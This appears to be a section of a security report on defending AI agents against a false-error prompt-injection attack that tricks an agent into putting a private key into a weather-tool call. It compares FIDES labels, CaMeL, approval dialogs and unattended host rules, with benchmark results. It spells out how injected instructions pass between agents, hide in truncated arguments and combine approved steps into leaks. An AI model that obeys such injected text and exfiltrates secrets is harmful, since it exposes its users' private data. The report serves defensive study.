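### The weather attack with labelled data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before each call. FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers, uses two kinds. One records whether data comes from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give rules for combining them. If an argument depends on two pieces of data, it is trusted only if both are, and only people who may read both may read the result:

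readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose a host applies this to the weather attack:

1. The user asks for the weather on 14 March. The request counts as trusted and contains nothing private, so the host sends `03/14` to the weather tool.
2. The false error comes back, and the host labels it untrusted because it came from an outside service. FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
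3. The model asks a second, quarantined model to find a temperature in the variable. The quarantined model has no tools, and the host can restrict its answer to a number or "none". It answers "none", and the agent tells the user that it couldn't get a forecast.
4. Suppose instead that the main model opens the variable, which FIDES permits. The whole conversation now counts as untrusted. The model believes the error and asks for the key file. A strict policy would refuse, but suppose this one doesn't. The file server returns the key with a label that names the user as its only permitted reader.
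5. The model writes `03/14 EXAMPLE-KEY-4F9C` into a weather call. Anyone may read the date, but only the user may read the key, so only the user may read the combination. The operator of the weather API is not on that list, and the host refuses to send the call.

The model is completely deceived in step 5, but the key stays where it is. This holds even with a free-text argument, because the host checks the label rather than the wording.

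The protection depends on correct labels. If somebody has marked the key file as public, the call goes through. It also goes through if the attacker asks for a secret that the recipient is already allowed to read. Costa and colleagues also assume that tool definitions are trustworthy, so a company would still need to review those.

They also treat the agent's replies to the user as harmless. A false error that gets the agent to ask the user for a password could therefore pass these checks. The password would then arrive in a user message, which FIDES labels trusted and public by default.

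Labels also spread to whatever an agent writes after reading labelled data, because that text may depend on the data. Once an agent has read a private itinerary, the host may refuse a weather lookup for the destination, even though the user would happily reveal the date. FIDES addresses this by also recording the type of each value. A yes-or-no answer or a choice from a short list can carry far less information than a string, so a policy can let such values through. A developer could make the same exception for a date that the quarantined model extracts from the itinerary.

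### What FIDES blocks and what it costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. After removing cases that the benchmark misjudged, they counted 152 injected attacks that an ordinary agent carried out. FIDES allowed none with its label checks on and 21 without them, so hiding text in variables was not enough by itself.

The next table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack. The middle row is an ordinary agent with label checks but without FIDES's variables or quarantined model.

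| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Label checks only | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

A simple average of the four columns falls sharply, from 84% without protection to 50% with FIDES, although FIDES did better than label checks alone everywhere except in travel. The researchers attribute part of the loss to GPT-4o, which confused variable names and made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

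A better model can't recover all of the tasks lost under FIDES. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as schedule a payment. FIDES deliberately blocks these because it checks only where text came from, so it can't distinguish a bill with payment instructions from a file with an attacker's instructions.

### CaMeL and its 2026 successor

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates the two models more strictly. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program containing every call the agent may make. A quarantined model without tools processes the data those calls return. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks security policies before each call.

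For the weather question, the program would call `check_weather` with `03/14`, have the quarantined model extract the temperature, and show the temperature to the user. A false error can't add a file read, because the model that writes the program never receives the error.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. Later tests support the claim about attacks better than the claim about performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was smaller,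 13.4 points, for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Lin and colleagues also found a large loss.

Most of the failures happened because a result showed that the agent needed another step, which its program didn't include. A user who asks the agent to fix whatever is wrong with a server is asking for work whose steps depend on earlier results. CaMeL also needs the format of every tool's output before it writes the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues added these formats to the tool descriptions by hand. MCP makes output schemas optional, so many developers would have to do the same.

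The program can include error handling, which an attacker can trigger with a false error. In one of the published runs, the model wrote a program that checks whether an answer begins with an error notice and, if so, sends a simpler version of the question. A false error could trigger that second call but couldn't change its contents. The risk is greater if the model has written a program that responds to a failed login by reading a settings file and retrying with a password from it. A false error would then make the program send the password as written, and only a policy on where the password may go would stop it.

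Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any such policies, so their figures measure how well a fixed plan resists new instructions, but not how well CaMeL stops private data from leaving through a call already in the plan.

The remaining attacks all passed from one agent to another. In the demonstration, a user asks for job applications to be summarized and the summary sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent reads the applications from a database, where an attacker has planted an instruction. A coordinating agent puts the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. Each agent runs CaMeL, but the third treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emails the applicants' details to the attacker. A false error could spread the same way if one agent reports it and another treats the report as a request.

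Their successor, multi-CaMeL, separates the request from the data. A coordinating agent writes an instruction such as "send the provided content to the recipient" and attaches the content as a variable, which the next agent's planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so an agent can't pass on even an email from the user's manager as a list of tasks for another agent. No attack succeeded in the same tests. Completion of industrial tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

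The absence of successful attacks with CaMeL is limited evidence that it works, because GPT-5.5 also recorded none without it. The researchers warn that attacks stronger than the benchmark's might still work on GPT-5.5. Their interpreter can also fail to track a value's origin when the value depends on which branch of the program ran.

### What a person sees on the retry

Many hosts leave the last decision to the user. In the weather attack, the host may first ask whether the agent can read a private key file. A user who sees the path and knows what it means has a good chance of stopping the attack there. The host may then ask whether the agent can call `check_weather` again. This call's argument starts with the expected date, followed by the key. If the dialog shows only the start of the argument, the retry looks like the call the user just approved.

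Huang and colleagues examined this in November 2025. One of their attacks used the adding tool with the `sidenote` parameter and put the request for secret files in the tool's description. In a false-error attack, the request would come from the error message instead, but the argument on the user's screen would look much the same. The table gives their ratings. "Partial" in the second column means the attack ran but met warnings or other limits.

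| Client | Protected against the file-reading attack | Arguments visible to the user | Warnings about risky steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| Claude Code | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Cursor | No | Low | No |
| Cline | Yes | High | Yes |
| Continue | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Langflow | Partial | Low | Partial |

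In Cursor, the user saw a request to add two numbers while the contents of both secret files went into the hidden argument. Only Cline got the top rating for visibility, and even that rating is doubtful. A companion study, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), reports that users of both Cline and Claude Desktop have to scroll sideways to see long values in full.

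The clients didn't all run the same model, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the host. For example, much of Claude Desktop's protection came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused to read the files. A model that believed a false error wouldn't refuse, and the user would have to rely on the dialog. The clients were also 2025 versions, and their makers may have changed the dialogs since.

There is less evidence on approval fatigue than the frequent warnings about it suggest. The companion study assumes that users approve calls without inspecting them carefully. The interviews by Song and colleagues come closer to measuring this, but they record only what people said about their own habits. A better experiment would put a secret into one of many routine requests and count how many people approved that request.

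The NSA also points out that a server the user has already approved can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without a new request for consent.

A host could make approval more useful by asking less often and giving more detail when it asks. With labels like those FIDES uses, it could allow ordinary weather lookups without asking and, on the retry, tell the user that the call would send the contents of a private key file to the weather service. Few people would click "Allow" on that. But even a good dialog rules out unattended work, because an agent that sorts bug reports overnight can't wait until morning for each answer.

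### Approved steps that combine into a leak

When an agent works unattended, the host's rules replace the user's approval. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes how Elad Meged of the security company Novee tested such rules. He attacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were running in the companies' own repositories with default or recommended settings. He found weaknesses in all three, and Anthropic's pipeline disclosed secrets.

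The attacks began with injected text, but Meged locates the flaws in how the hosts combined their decisions. A host approved a command because the command only read data, and later published the output by default. Each decision was reasonable alone, but together they made private data public. In OpenAI's case, one stage of a job could write files that the next stage trusted.

Anthropic fixed each problem he reported, and he kept finding new routes. The last one needed no connection to an attacker's server and left nothing in the logs, so a company that watched only for suspicious connections would have missed it.

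The weather attack has the same structure as a false-error attack, though none of these attacks was one. A user may have allowed the agent to read the SSH folder last week, for a good reason, and allowed weather lookups permanently. Neither permission covers sending the folder's contents in a weather lookup, but a host that checks each call separately will allow both.

Meged recommends checking again when a later step uses the data, instead of relying on the earlier approval. For the weather tool, that means checking where the argument came from just before the call goes out. For a coding agent, it means checking a command's output before posting it. A strict output check would stop the agent from posting test logs in a public discussion, but outside contributors often need those logs to see why their code failed.
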